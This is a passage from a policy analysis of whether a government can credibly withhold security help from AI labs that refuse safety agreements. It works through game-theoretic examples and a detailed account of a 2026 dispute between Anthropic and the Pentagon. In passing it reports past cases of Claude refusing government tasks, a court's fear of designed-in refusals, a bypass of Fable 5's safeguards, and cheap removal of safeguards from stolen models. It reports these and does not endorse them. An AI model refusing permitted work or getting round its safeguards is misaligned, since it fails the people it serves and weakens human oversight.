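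Removing a stolen model's safeguards would probably be cheap too. The House chairmen say it costs a few thousand dollars in computing for an open-weight model like Zhipu's. Lohn's testimony and the chairmen's report both suggest that hacking is a greater danger than lost sales, which makes the theft a threat to the whole country and not just to the lab.

Models behind the frontier can do damage too. The chairmen describe attacks on several large South Korean banks in late September and early October in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This supports both sides of the argument, because it shows that a capable model can do real harm when misused and that attackers don't have to steal an American one.

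### Which labs are worth protecting

The harm from a theft depends on how far the lost model exceeds what the rival already has. Let m be the number of months before the rival would have had an equally good model anyway, and v the harm done by each month that it has one early. Then, roughly,

H = m × v.

In an example with invented numbers, v is $20 billion a month. A lab five months ahead of the rival then has an H of $100 billion, as in the main example of the three-move game. Help costing $1 billion prevented $20 billion of expected harm there. A second American lab, two months behind the first, would still be three months ahead of the rival, so its H would be $60 billion and help would prevent $12 billion of expected harm. The government would prefer to leave a lab unprotected only if the lab's lead over the rival was less than about a week.

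With a smaller v, the government could credibly threaten to withhold help from some labs that were well ahead of China. For example, if the model had no especially dangerous abilities and each month's lead was worth only $1 billion, the lab would have to be more than five months ahead before help was worth its cost.

The formula leaves out several things. The first month of a lead probably matters more than the fifth, because defenders have fixed less by then. A rival could also use a stolen model or the methods behind it to build better models, so the harm might continue after m months. And a lab can be far ahead in one ability and behind in the rest. If a lab with a mediocre general model had the best one for designing viruses, the government would have to judge the lab by that ability.

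A rival that has already stolen the leading lab's weights would gain little from stealing a second lab's slightly weaker model, so the government could refuse to help that lab without much harm. But its threat to refuse help would become credible only after the theft it most wanted to prevent.

The premise that a theft hurts the country no matter which lab is robbed is strong for every lab clearly ahead of the best Chinese models. It is weaker for a lab whose models are no better than Kimi K3, unless that lab has valuable methods or a list of unpatched software flaws. If the American lead keeps shrinking, more labs will be in this weaker position. The government could then refuse them security help more easily, but it would have less reason to recruit them.

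### A warning for every lab

The government didn't choose between the labs when it responded to distillation. In the April memorandum, Kratsios promised to share information about the campaigns with "U.S. AI companies", and Just Security mentions no requirement that a company first accept safety commitments. In the public September advisory, the three agencies advised American AI companies as a group to look for suspicious accounts, alter their answers to suspected copiers and share intelligence with each other, according to *NSA, FBI & CISA Issue Advisory on China-Based AI Distillation Campaigns* (Edwards, 2026).

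The agencies had a practical reason to include every lab. Copiers spread their requests over many companies, so no single lab can see a whole campaign, and if the government excluded one, the others would lose its records. By April, according to The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already begun sharing information to detect copying, though uncertainty about competition law limited how much they shared.

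The advisory is only modest evidence that a government would give an uncooperative lab more expensive help. Publishing a warning costs very little, and a public document can't exclude one company. No lab had refused a safety agreement that was a condition of the warning, so officials had no threat to carry out. Still, the advisory was useful to Anthropic, whose models all six Chinese companies had copied, in a year when it was in a serious dispute with the government. If officials had wanted to treat Anthropic differently, they could have done so more easily by withholding the classified intelligence behind the advisory.

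## Anthropic and the US government in 2026

The American government has not publicly threatened to withhold security help from a lab that refuses a safety agreement. The closest test of such a threat is a 2026 dispute in which the government punished Anthropic for refusing its terms on military use of the Claude models. Although Anthropic was the side that wanted tighter limits, the dispute gives some evidence of how far officials will punish a company whose models they need.

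### The ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had treated Anthropic as a trusted supplier. A Pentagon agency gave the company a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon also gave it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic allowed the military some uses that it denied ordinary customers, including offensive hacking. But it always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons kill without human control.

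In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing surveillance law did not account for what AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

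The Pentagon held that a private company should not decide which lawful operations the military can carry out. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised them and would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for directing private industry for national defence, to force it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

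Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Hegseth signed a determination on 3 March that Claude was a significant supply-chain risk, that Anthropic received notice the next day, and that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer gave staff at most 180 days to remove Anthropic's products.

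The government carried out its threat at once, so the threat was credible, but Anthropic still refused, much as Pakistan had kept its nuclear programme despite American sanctions. Anthropic could afford to lose the government as a customer. Government contracts made up less than 1% of its revenue, according to the prospectus for its public share sale, which Mint reported on in *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. The ban on contractors was more dangerous. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* notes that Anthropic gave the court evidence of possible cancellations worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars.

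### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth had used two laws to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, so on 9 March the company brought two cases, one in San Francisco and one in Washington. The San Francisco judge temporarily blocked the government's measures on 27 March (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*), and the government appealed on 2 April (TechNet, *Trade Associations Amicus Brief*, 2026). On 8 April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other label. The judges thought that interfering with how the Pentagon got its AI while the United States was at war with Iran was worse than letting one company lose money.

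On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in San Francisco. She found that officials had illegally punished the company for criticising the government and had wanted to make a public example of it. Their only justification for the three measures they took was a four-page memorandum, written after two of them. The government had mainly argued that Anthropic could secretly access Claude after the military had installed it, but it largely abandoned that claim in court. Lin noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic after punishing it, telling the company "we are very close here". But she accepted that the Pentagon was free to choose its own suppliers.

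The appeals court in Washington upheld the second label by two votes to one on 25 September. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains how both rulings can stand. The law in Lin's case covers the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a system, while the law in the Washington case covers manipulation by "any person". Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude to refuse national security tasks that the Pentagon thought its contract allowed. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but considered its motives irrelevant.

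The majority also took into account earlier cases in which Claude had refused government tasks, although Anthropic had since fixed the problems (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). Judge Karen Henderson dissented, writing that the law did not treat a contractor's honest and open enforcement of restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

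The two courts disagreed about why the government acted, which affects what the dispute shows about threats. If Lin is right, officials were trying to teach other labs a lesson, and R in the three-move game is the value of that lesson. The Washington majority found that Hegseth acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its public statements about AI safety. On that view, he was mainly getting rid of a supplier he considered unreliable, so the dispute is weaker evidence of whether a government will hurt itself to punish a lab.

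If the government wanted to deter other labs from setting limits on military use, it doesn't seem to have deterred OpenAI. In July, OpenAI said that its Pentagon contracts ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The contracts' exact wording might leave the Pentagon more freedom than Anthropic's terms did. But if OpenAI's description is accurate, the Pentagon accepted similar limits from a company with which it had no dispute.

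### The agencies that kept using Claude

Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) cites a CNBC report that the military kept using Anthropic's Claude models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks failed. The Pentagon also wanted Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it removed the company's products. The six-month period could have been an orderly way to change suppliers, so it isn't strong evidence that the Pentagon was unwilling to punish Anthropic.

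The NSA is a better example, because it began using a new Anthropic model after the ban. In April, Axios cited two sources who said the NSA was using Mythos Preview, a hacking model that Anthropic had restricted to about 40 organisations. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was then arguing in court that using Anthropic's products endangered national security. The Pentagon and Anthropic declined to comment, and the NSA did not respond.

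The same month, Amodei met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Both sides called the meeting productive, and sources told Axios that the next steps would focus on how departments other than the Pentagon might use Mythos. Some defence officials still insisted that the military couldn't rely on Anthropic when it needed to. Others in the administration wanted the fight to end so that they could use Anthropic's models.

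Wiles personally approved an arrangement for Anthropic to keep supplying the NSA, according to a New York Times report relayed by The Decoder's *Anthropic may keep supplying Claude to the NSA*. The intelligence agencies didn't have enough of Nvidia's newest chips to run current models from OpenAI and others, but Anthropic's Mythos could run on older ones. The two sides were still finalising a contract that would stop the model from processing Americans' data and reportedly left out the "any lawful use" language. The White House wanted to use this contract as a template for those with other companies.

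If that report is right, one part of the government was ready to accept much of what another part had punished Anthropic for demanding. The agencies also had different needs. The NSA might easily accept a limit on using Americans' data if it mainly wanted the model for foreign targets and its own defences. Current and former officials told the New York Times that the agency was using Mythos to test the defences of American military networks and assessing how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

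### The June shutdown

By early June the dispute seemed to be easing in parts of the government, according to CNA's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its new Mythos 5 model with safeguards meant to block the model's hacking abilities. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Another American company then told officials that researchers had found a way around the safeguards.

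On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Amodei a letter requiring a licence before any foreigner anywhere could use Mythos 5 or Fable 5. The rule covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Reuters reported that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models. The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, a Bloomberg report, said Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions but cited laws on foreign military intelligence.

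Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from Americans at such short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone that night. It thought the government had overreacted, since the bypass revealed only minor software flaws that other public models could also find. It argued that nobody could release a new frontier model if officials applied the same standard to every company. Export lawyers doubted that the Commerce Department had the authority, because customers use these models over the internet, which the department's rules don't normally treat as an export.

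The restrictions also hurt American intelligence. In late June, DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) that parts of the NSA had lost the model. On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter exempting certain "trusted partners" and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic could then restore the model to a group of American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). The government lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June.

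### The dispute at the start of December

On 13 October Anthropic asked the Washington appeals court to reconsider its ruling, arguing that the majority had turned a law against hostile foreign actors into one that could cover every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no broadly important legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favoured the executive.

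Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, repeated in September that Anthropic was a supply chain risk, according to the Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*. He said so again on CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. Michael complained that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, much more than the two uses the company says it refused. He said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities" or for anything else that Anthropic refused to do.

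On 1 December, unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026) reported that vetted cybersecurity teams in the American public sector could now use Mythos 5.2 on an Amazon cloud service built for government work. Approved customers could also use it for work covered by American arms-export rules. Public bodies could therefore get Anthropic's hacking model while the Pentagon still called the company a danger to its supply chain. But the announcement came from Anthropic, and it doesn't show how many agencies signed up.

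### What the government took away, used and protected

The government ended Anthropic's Pentagon contracts and excluded it from other companies' defence work. For eighteen days in June, it also required the company to have a licence to serve foreign customers. Meanwhile, agencies kept using Claude in the Iran war and Mythos at the NSA. The government mostly punished Anthropic where the military could buy from another supplier, and kept using its models where they were hard to replace.

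The evidence on protective help is indirect and doesn't settle whether Anthropic got more or less of it after February. Trump publicly ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and doing business with it, but the order didn't forbid them to warn the company about foreign spies. Hegseth went further and threatened to end Anthropic's partnerships with any agency. Yet by May, Anthropic had renegotiated its agreement to let the Commerce Department's centre test its models.

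The government's tests of Fable 5 and the almost daily technical meetings after the June letter also show that officials and Anthropic were still in close contact. Officials could have used these contacts to warn Anthropic about a foreign intelligence service. But the reported talks were about what customers could get the models to do, not how well Anthropic guarded the weights. The September warning about Chinese copying covered Anthropic's models too, but it was public and went to every American lab.

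Whether Anthropic kept its Top Secret clearance would be a better clue. A company normally needs a clearance to receive classified information on its premises, so losing it would make detailed warnings harder to get. If the Pentagon let Anthropic keep the clearance, it was still trusting the company with secrets while calling it a security risk. The NSA's plan to run Mythos on classified networks suggests that some classified work continued, but the agency could install a model there without helping Anthropic secure its own offices and servers.

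Lutnick's June letter shows that officials were worried enough about foreign spies using Anthropic's models to intervene in the middle of the dispute. But they restricted the company instead of helping to protect it. A licence can limit who uses a model through Anthropic's servers, but it doesn't stop a spy from copying the weights.

### Depending on a lab and protecting it

A government can badly need a lab's product without protecting the lab's weights. If the NSA runs a copy of Mythos on its own classified network, it protects that copy, but a spy who breaks into Anthropic can still steal the same model. A government may also want to protect a lab whose products it never buys, because a rival could steal the lab's model and use it against the country.

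A formula for each decision shows why need for a product is weak evidence about protection. Let U be the yearly value to the government of using the lab's model, and U′ the yearly value of the best replacement it can actually run. With R again as the lesson to other labs, the government keeps using the model if

U − U′ > R.

It keeps protecting the weights if, as in the three-move game, the harm this prevents is greater than the cost of help plus the lesson:

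(p₀ − p₁)H > k + R.

For example, suppose (with invented numbers) that Mythos is worth $3 billion a year to the NSA, the best alternative that runs on the NSA's old chips is worth $0.5 billion, and the lesson from dropping Anthropic is worth $2 billion. The NSA should keep using Mythos, because switching would lose $2.5 billion. With new chips, it might run a competitor's model worth $2.5 billion, so dropping Anthropic would lose only $0.5 billion, which is less than the lesson is worth. But a theft of Anthropic's weights would be as harmful as before. If protecting them costs $1 billion and prevents $20 billion of expected harm, as in the main example of the three-move game, the government should still do so.

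The White House has taken steps that could make the NSA less dependent on Anthropic. It approved $9 billion for new AI chips, subject to congressional approval, and in June it encouraged agencies to buy from several AI companies. These steps would make it easier to stop buying from a lab that refused the government's terms, but they would not make the lab's weights less useful to a foreign spy.

Depending on a lab can still give the government an extra reason to protect it. If the NSA uses Mythos to look for weaknesses in American military networks, a spy with the same model could look for the ones the Pentagon hasn't fixed yet. The NSA might also learn about gaps in the lab's security by working with it. These are reasons to expect the NSA to protect the lab, but they don't show that it did.

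### Evidence on both sides

The dispute supports the view that a government's need for a lab's technology eventually outweighs its wish to punish the lab. The NSA used Mythos despite the Pentagon's ban, the White House approved the arrangement, and officials were prepared to drop the "any lawful use" language they had earlier demanded. The officials who gave way mostly worked in computer security and intelligence, the fields that would provide most of the security help to labs. If they wouldn't give up a useful hacking tool to punish Anthropic, they would probably be even less willing to let a rival state steal it.

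However, the Pentagon kept up its punishment for nine months, and Hegseth was willing to lose a model whose abilities he had called "exquisite". He had other suppliers, so losing it harmed the military much less than the theft of a frontier model would harm the country. The June order is better evidence that officials will accept harm to their own intelligence work, because parts of the NSA lost a model that was hard to replace.

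But Lutnick may not have expected that harm. He had demanded licences for foreigners, and Anthropic shut the models down for everyone because it couldn't tell which users were foreign. Within two weeks he had exempted some trusted partners. His stated worry was foreign intelligence services, not Anthropic's refusal to accept the Pentagon's terms. The order may show that a government will give up some of its own access to a model to keep it away from rivals. A government with that priority would have a strong reason to protect an uncooperative lab's weights.

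The agencies had conflicting aims, even if the earlier dispute made officials harsher in June, as critics could reasonably suspect. The Pentagon was fighting Anthropic, the NSA wanted its models, and the Commerce Department restricted them days after the government had reportedly approved Fable 5 for release. A lab in that position can't be sure that the agency with the strongest reason to help will get its way, even if helping is clearly best for the country. The NSA's arrangement needed approval from the White House chief of staff, and a smaller lab might not get that attention.

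The case is also an imperfect match for the threat to withhold security help. Anthropic refused to loosen limits on its models, while a lab that rejected a safety agreement would be refusing to accept limits. Anthropic did cooperate with the government on testing, and in late September it signed the White House's voluntary safety accord. As far as is known, nobody told the company it would lose protection against foreign spies, so officials never had to choose between carrying out that threat and backing down.

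The court cases suggest that carrying out the threat could also expose a government to a legal challenge. Lin accepted that officials could choose their suppliers, but not that they could punish a company for criticising them. A lab that lost security help after publicly opposing a safety agreement could make a similar argument. It would first have to find out that an agency had stopped sending it classified warnings, and it might still lose, since the Washington judges were much more willing than Lin to defer to the Pentagon.

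## Tiered support: keeping back only part of the help

A government could give every lab basic protective help, whether or not the lab had signed a safety agreement, and reserve the rest for labs that cooperate. A lab that refused to cooperate would then lose some help without becoming an easy target. The American government already gives such basic help to companies that work for the Pentagon.

### Free help for defence contractors

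The NSA offers free cybersecurity services to any company that has a Pentagon contract or subcontract, or has access to the Pentagon's non-public information. NSA's *DIB Cybersecurity Services*, whose title refers to the "defense industrial base" of companies that supply the military, lists four:

- a filter that stops a company's computers from connecting to websites known to be malicious;
- a search of the company's internet-facing systems for weaknesses, with a list of what to fix first;
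- threat intelligence that the NSA doesn't publish;
- automated penetration tests, in which software attacks the company's internal network as an intruder would.

A company can take one service or all four. It signs a simple form, and enrolment sometimes takes less than half an hour. It doesn't have to tell the NSA about break-ins, though its contracts may require it to report them. The Pentagon pays for the services because contractors keep sensitive military information on their own networks. Bailey Bickley, who leads the work, said in an NSA news story that helping was in the NSA's and the Pentagon's own interest. The NSA also gets records of the sites the companies' computers tried to reach, which its analysts use to study how foreign hackers target contractors.

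Few contractors have accepted the offer, even though the help was free and came with almost no conditions. The NSA (2024) reported that 1,000 companies had enrolled, at most 1% of the more than 100,000 that supply the military. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, puts the number of suppliers at about 200,000. A handful of frontier labs would be much easier to reach than 100,000 suppliers, but some might still decline an open offer.

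In penetration tests of 200 small contractors, the software found 50,000 vulnerabilities, and the companies fixed more than 70% of them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#BHUSA* (2025). Defense One (2025) adds that the fixes came soon after the tests. At one research company, the software took five minutes to reach more than three million files, some of them about nuclear-powered submarines and aircraft carriers. The NSA also says that its services blocked 3.4 million threats to about 20 suppliers of the American command in Europe, 3.2 million of them using its own intelligence.

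These figures come from the NSA and the company that sells it the testing software. They count flaws and blocked connections, not thefts prevented, and they include no comparison with similar companies that got no help. They are good evidence that many small contractors were easy to break into, but weaker evidence of how much safer those contractors are now.

A frontier lab would probably gain less than a small contractor does. Bickley said Chinese hackers prefer to get in through publicly known, unfixed flaws, and a lab can pay its own staff to find those. The intelligence is harder to replace. *DC3 Seeks New Contractors for DCISE Voluntary Cyber Information-Sharing Program* (Host, 2026) reports that a similar programme run by the Pentagon's Cyber Crime Center has 1,300 member companies, and that up to 95% of its threat data is not available from commercial sources.

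AI companies whose models the military uses are already among the contractors that Bickley wants to protect. But a company qualifies for the NSA's services only if it works with the Pentagon, so a lab that lost its defence contracts could lose the services even if nobody intended to leave it exposed. Anthropic may have been in that position after February 2026, although its work for the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon, could have kept it eligible. To turn the programme into basic help for every frontier lab, the government would have to drop the requirement to work with the Pentagon.

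### When the penalty is losing a contract

The Pentagon had planned to be stricter with the same contractors through the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). From 10 November 2026, companies that handle sensitive but unclassified information would have had to pass an independent assessment before winning a contract, according to Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026).

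This threat to withhold contracts should be easier to carry out than a threat to withhold protection. If a supplier of machine parts fails its assessment, the Pentagon can buy from another that passed. It loses only the difference between the two suppliers, and its information is safer because the careless supplier no longer has it. But a government that withholds protection from a careless AI lab leaves the lab's model exposed to theft.

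Even so, the Pentagon suspended the requirement on 13 July. Government research had suggested that it would drive many companies out of defence work when the military urgently needed their innovations, according to SC Media's *Pentagon suspends CMMC phase 2 cybersecurity requirements* (2026). The Small Business Administration estimated that an independent certification would cost a small company $593,800. In September the Pentagon wrote the suspension into its instructions to contracting officers, as MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2* describes.

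Excluding one supplier does little harm only while others can replace it. If thousands fail or leave together, the replacements disappear too. Similarly, a central bank that could let one bank fail can't let them all fail. The Pentagon could have turned away a single careless company, but it didn't want to lose a large part of its supply base. With only about five frontier labs, a government could run short of replacements after excluding one or two.

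The suspension doesn't prove that the threat was empty. The Pentagon's stated aims included cutting red tape, and it kept the underlying rules. Contractors still have to implement 110 security controls, assess themselves and report cyber incidents within 72 hours. But officials gave up the independent check that would have shown them which companies to exclude.

### The game with two tiers

In the three-move game, a government gave a lab either all its help or none. Now suppose that basic help costs $1 billion and cuts the yearly chance of theft from 30% to 15%. For another $1 billion, an upper tier cuts it to 10%. These numbers are invented, like the ones they build on. Let p′ be the chance of theft with basic help alone, and k′ the extra cost of the upper tier. The government prefers to refuse a holdout the upper tier only if

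(p′ − p₁)H < k′.

If a theft would cost the country $100 billion, the upper tier prevents $5 billion of expected harm. Refusing it saves $1 billion, so the country ends up $4 billion worse off. That is a much smaller loss than the $19 billion from refusing all help in the original example, but the government would still rather give in.

Withholding only the upper tier is easier for the government to carry out, but it also gives the lab less reason to join the agreement. A theft would cost the lab $20 billion, so the upper tier is worth $1 billion to it, while joining costs $2 billion. The lab would therefore hold out even if it were certain that the government would refuse. Each percentage point of theft risk costs the country $1 billion and the lab $0.2 billion, and dividing the help into tiers doesn't change that ratio.

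If the upper tier cost $6 billion, the government could credibly refuse it, because the protection would be worth less than its price. But the government would have no security reason to give that tier to members either. It would pay an extra $1 billion for each signature, and the lab would still get only $1 billion of protection for an agreement that cost it $2 billion.

A government gets around this by reserving a private benefit, something valuable to the lab that the country loses little by refusing. Let b be the benefit's value to the lab, and g the country's loss from refusing it, minus any savings. If every lab gets full protection anyway, the lab joins when b is greater than c, the cost of joining. The government will refuse the benefit to a holdout when g is less than R, the value of the lesson to other labs. Suppose R is $0.5 billion, and the benefit is a contract that another lab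 could carry out almost as well.

| What the government reserves for members | Worth to the lab | Net loss to the country from refusing | Can the government refuse? | Would the lab join to get it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic help | $3bn | $14bn | No | Yes |
| Upper tier of protection | $1bn | $4bn | No | No |
| A contract another lab could take | $3bn | $0.3bn | Yes | Yes |

Only the contract passes both tests, and it has nothing to do with protection against spies, so the government could offer it without making any security help conditional. The contract would also have to be worth a lot to the lab, unlike the Pentagon work that Anthropic was willing to lose.

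Tiered support is therefore most useful when the upper tier consists mainly of private benefits. Real offers to labs tend to mix private benefits with protection, so the same test applies to each part of an offer.

### What a government could keep back from labs

The most ambitious plan for protecting labs is a national effort to reach SL5, the RAND security level meant to stop the most capable states. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, published it in an essay. Hackers from the NSA, the military's Cyber Command and the CIA would stage attacks on important AI systems every three months. Intelligence agencies would share information about threats, and officials would develop vetting for staff with access to sensitive systems. Defence research agencies would pay for more secure hardware and software, and the government would build highly secure data centres costing tens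 of billions of dollars. Adoption could be voluntary, rewarded or compulsory, so a government could reserve some of this help for labs that had signed a safety agreement.

The research would be the hardest part to withhold. Once a manufacturer sells a chip that resists tampering, a holdout can buy it too. The attack exercises and intelligence would be easy to withhold from a single lab, but that would leave the lab open to attack by the states the plan is meant to stop. The country would bear most of the harm from a break-in. IFP itself argues that companies experience only a fraction of it, and that a lab falls behind its competitors if it alone spends heavily on security. A lab that thinks this way may not mind missing demanding tests.

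A secure data centre is closer to a private benefit, at least in part. IFP proposes starting with small sites that run finished models and do sensitive work for government clients. A lab shut out of a site might lose that work to a competitor, and the country would lose little if the competitor's model was as good. But the site would also protect the weights kept there. Before construction, the government could reasonably decline to spend billions on one holdout. Once it had built a site with spare room, adding another lab would cost relatively little, and refusing would be harder.

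Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, proposes a smaller body, an AI Threat Fusion Center, where government and labs would exchange classified information. Her main concern is people who want to use AI for biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Agencies know more than labs about what such people are looking for, and labs can see suspicious requests to their models. Hersman presents the centre as one way to carry out President Trump's June memorandum, which gave agencies 120 days to build security partnerships with industry. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee also recommended sharing threat information.

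Shutting a holdout out of such a centre would cost the country twice. The lab would know less about the threats it faced, and the government would no longer get the lab's reports. If D is the value of those reports, the government should refuse only when

(p′ − p₁)H + D < k′.

D could be large for a popular model, because a lab with many customers sees many attempts at misuse. The lab would lose information that could help it design safeguards, and might have to block more harmless requests to be sure of stopping the dangerous ones. That could hurt its business, but probably less than committing to delay its best models would. The centre could still require labs to send reports to receive them, but a lab could send reports without signing a safety agreement.

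In June 2026 Congressman Latta of Ohio proposed the *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which would exempt companies from competition law when they share information or assistance with each other on serious AI security risks, including theft of weights and distillation for a hostile state. Any company could use the exemption without joining anything first. It would have to show that it had acted in good faith, and the part on information sharing would not cover price-fixing or boycotts. A second part would let companies jointly delay or limit a model to reduce such risks, if they notified the government first.

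Suppose Congress limited the first part to labs that had signed a safety agreement. Five labs can form ten pairs, and each pair can compare records of suspicious accounts. If one lab doesn't sign, six pairs remain. Assuming every pair is equally useful, the country loses 40% of the benefit. The holdout loses all four of its exchanges, and each of the other labs loses one of its four partners. These losses would be smaller in practice because some labs had already begun sharing without an exemption.

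The second part of the exemption, the right to delay models jointly, would be safer to reserve for members. A lab that doesn't plan to delay its models with the others would lose little protection without this right, so it would be unlikely to join an agreement to get it. A holdout would miss the first part, but that part also protects everyone else.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes the kind of trade that Latta left out, though not a safety agreement. Labs would get an antitrust exemption to cooperate against theft only if they committed to releasing open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent tests of the models' risks. The think tank wants to reduce dependence on Chinese models, which made up 41% of open-weight downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones.

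Congress could make this threat credible. If a lab shared information without qualifying for the exemption, a competitor or customer could sue it for breaking competition law, and the president couldn't order them not to.

That doesn't make the refusal any less harmful. A lab that declined the exemption would keep its models closed but would take a greater legal risk whenever it warned its competitors, and the country would have a weaker defence against copying. The leading labs already keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. If they valued keeping those models closed more than the exemption, the condition could prevent the cooperation that Congress wanted to encourage. Congress could avoid this by exempting all exchanges about theft and attaching the open-model condition to some other benefit.

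### Rationing without a refusal

The difficulty with all these proposals is that the help a lab can't buy, such as classified warnings, is both what a government would most like to bargain with and the least safe to withhold. The United States could withhold coded warhead locks from Pakistan partly because Pakistan could probably make its own.

However, a government that offers this help to everyone still can't give it to everyone at once. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which checks how contractors protect classified information, has too few staff and carries out less than 40% of its required inspections, according to GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026). GAO also found that the Pentagon had no plan for a shortage of private assessors for its certification scheme. The Cyber Crime Center temporarily stopped admitting companies to its own programme but had reopened it by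 April 2026, when Collins reported in *War Department's DIB Cybersecurity Program Seeking New Industry Partners* that it was looking for new members.

When experts are scarce, a government can help cooperative labs first without needing to threaten anyone. For example, if one team brings five equally advanced labs up to the upper tier one at a time, taking two months for each, the first lab gets its extra protection after two months and the last after ten. If the upper tier is worth $1 billion a year to a lab, going last instead of first costs it about $0.7 billion. The order doesn't change the country's expected losses, because one of the five labs would have been last anyway.

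The government can therefore keep its word, but the incentive is modest. A place at the front of the queue would persuade a lab to join only if joining cost less than $0.7 billion, and in the main example it costs $2 billion. The incentive would be stronger if spies preferred the easiest target, since they would concentrate on the last lab while it waited. Training a second team would weaken the incentive, but the government should still want one, because it would cut the five labs' total wait from 30 months to 18 and spare the country $5 billion of expected harm.

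The labs are unlikely to be equally important. If a theft from the holdout would cost the country $150 billion instead of $100 billion, helping a member first and the holdout last would add about $1.7 billion to the expected harm, compared with the reverse order. The NSA appears to prioritise defence contractors by importance. It has aimed its outreach at semiconductor manufacturers, suppliers of priority weapons and companies that matter for the defence of the Pacific. An agency that treated AI labs the same way would first help the lab with the most dangerous model, and would consider cooperation only when choosing between labs of similar importance.

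Serving cooperative labs first also has a practical benefit. If a lab gives testers full access and fixes what they find, the team can finish sooner and move on to the next lab. But this is cooperation on security, and a lab could open every server to the NSA and still refuse to delay its next release. If officials put such a lab last because it hadn't signed a safety agreement, they would be giving up faster protection to make a point, and the lab's lawyers might argue that in court.

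A queue also stops working as a penalty in an emergency. If intelligence officers learned that foreign spies were already inside a holdout's network, they would have strong reason to send the team there the same day, and the holdout can count on that. IFP suggests that small secure sites could take in models whose dangers became clear only after training. A holdout's model could easily be one of them, and the government would then be giving space to the lab it had put last.

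## Mandatory security floors: pipelines after 2021 and rules for AI labs

A government that wants every frontier lab well guarded can set a mandatory security floor instead of bargaining. This is a legal minimum that each lab must meet whether or not it has signed a safety agreement. The United States set such a floor for fuel pipelines in 2021, after a ransomware attack on a company that had put off its voluntary security reviews.

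### The pipeline company that postponed its reviews

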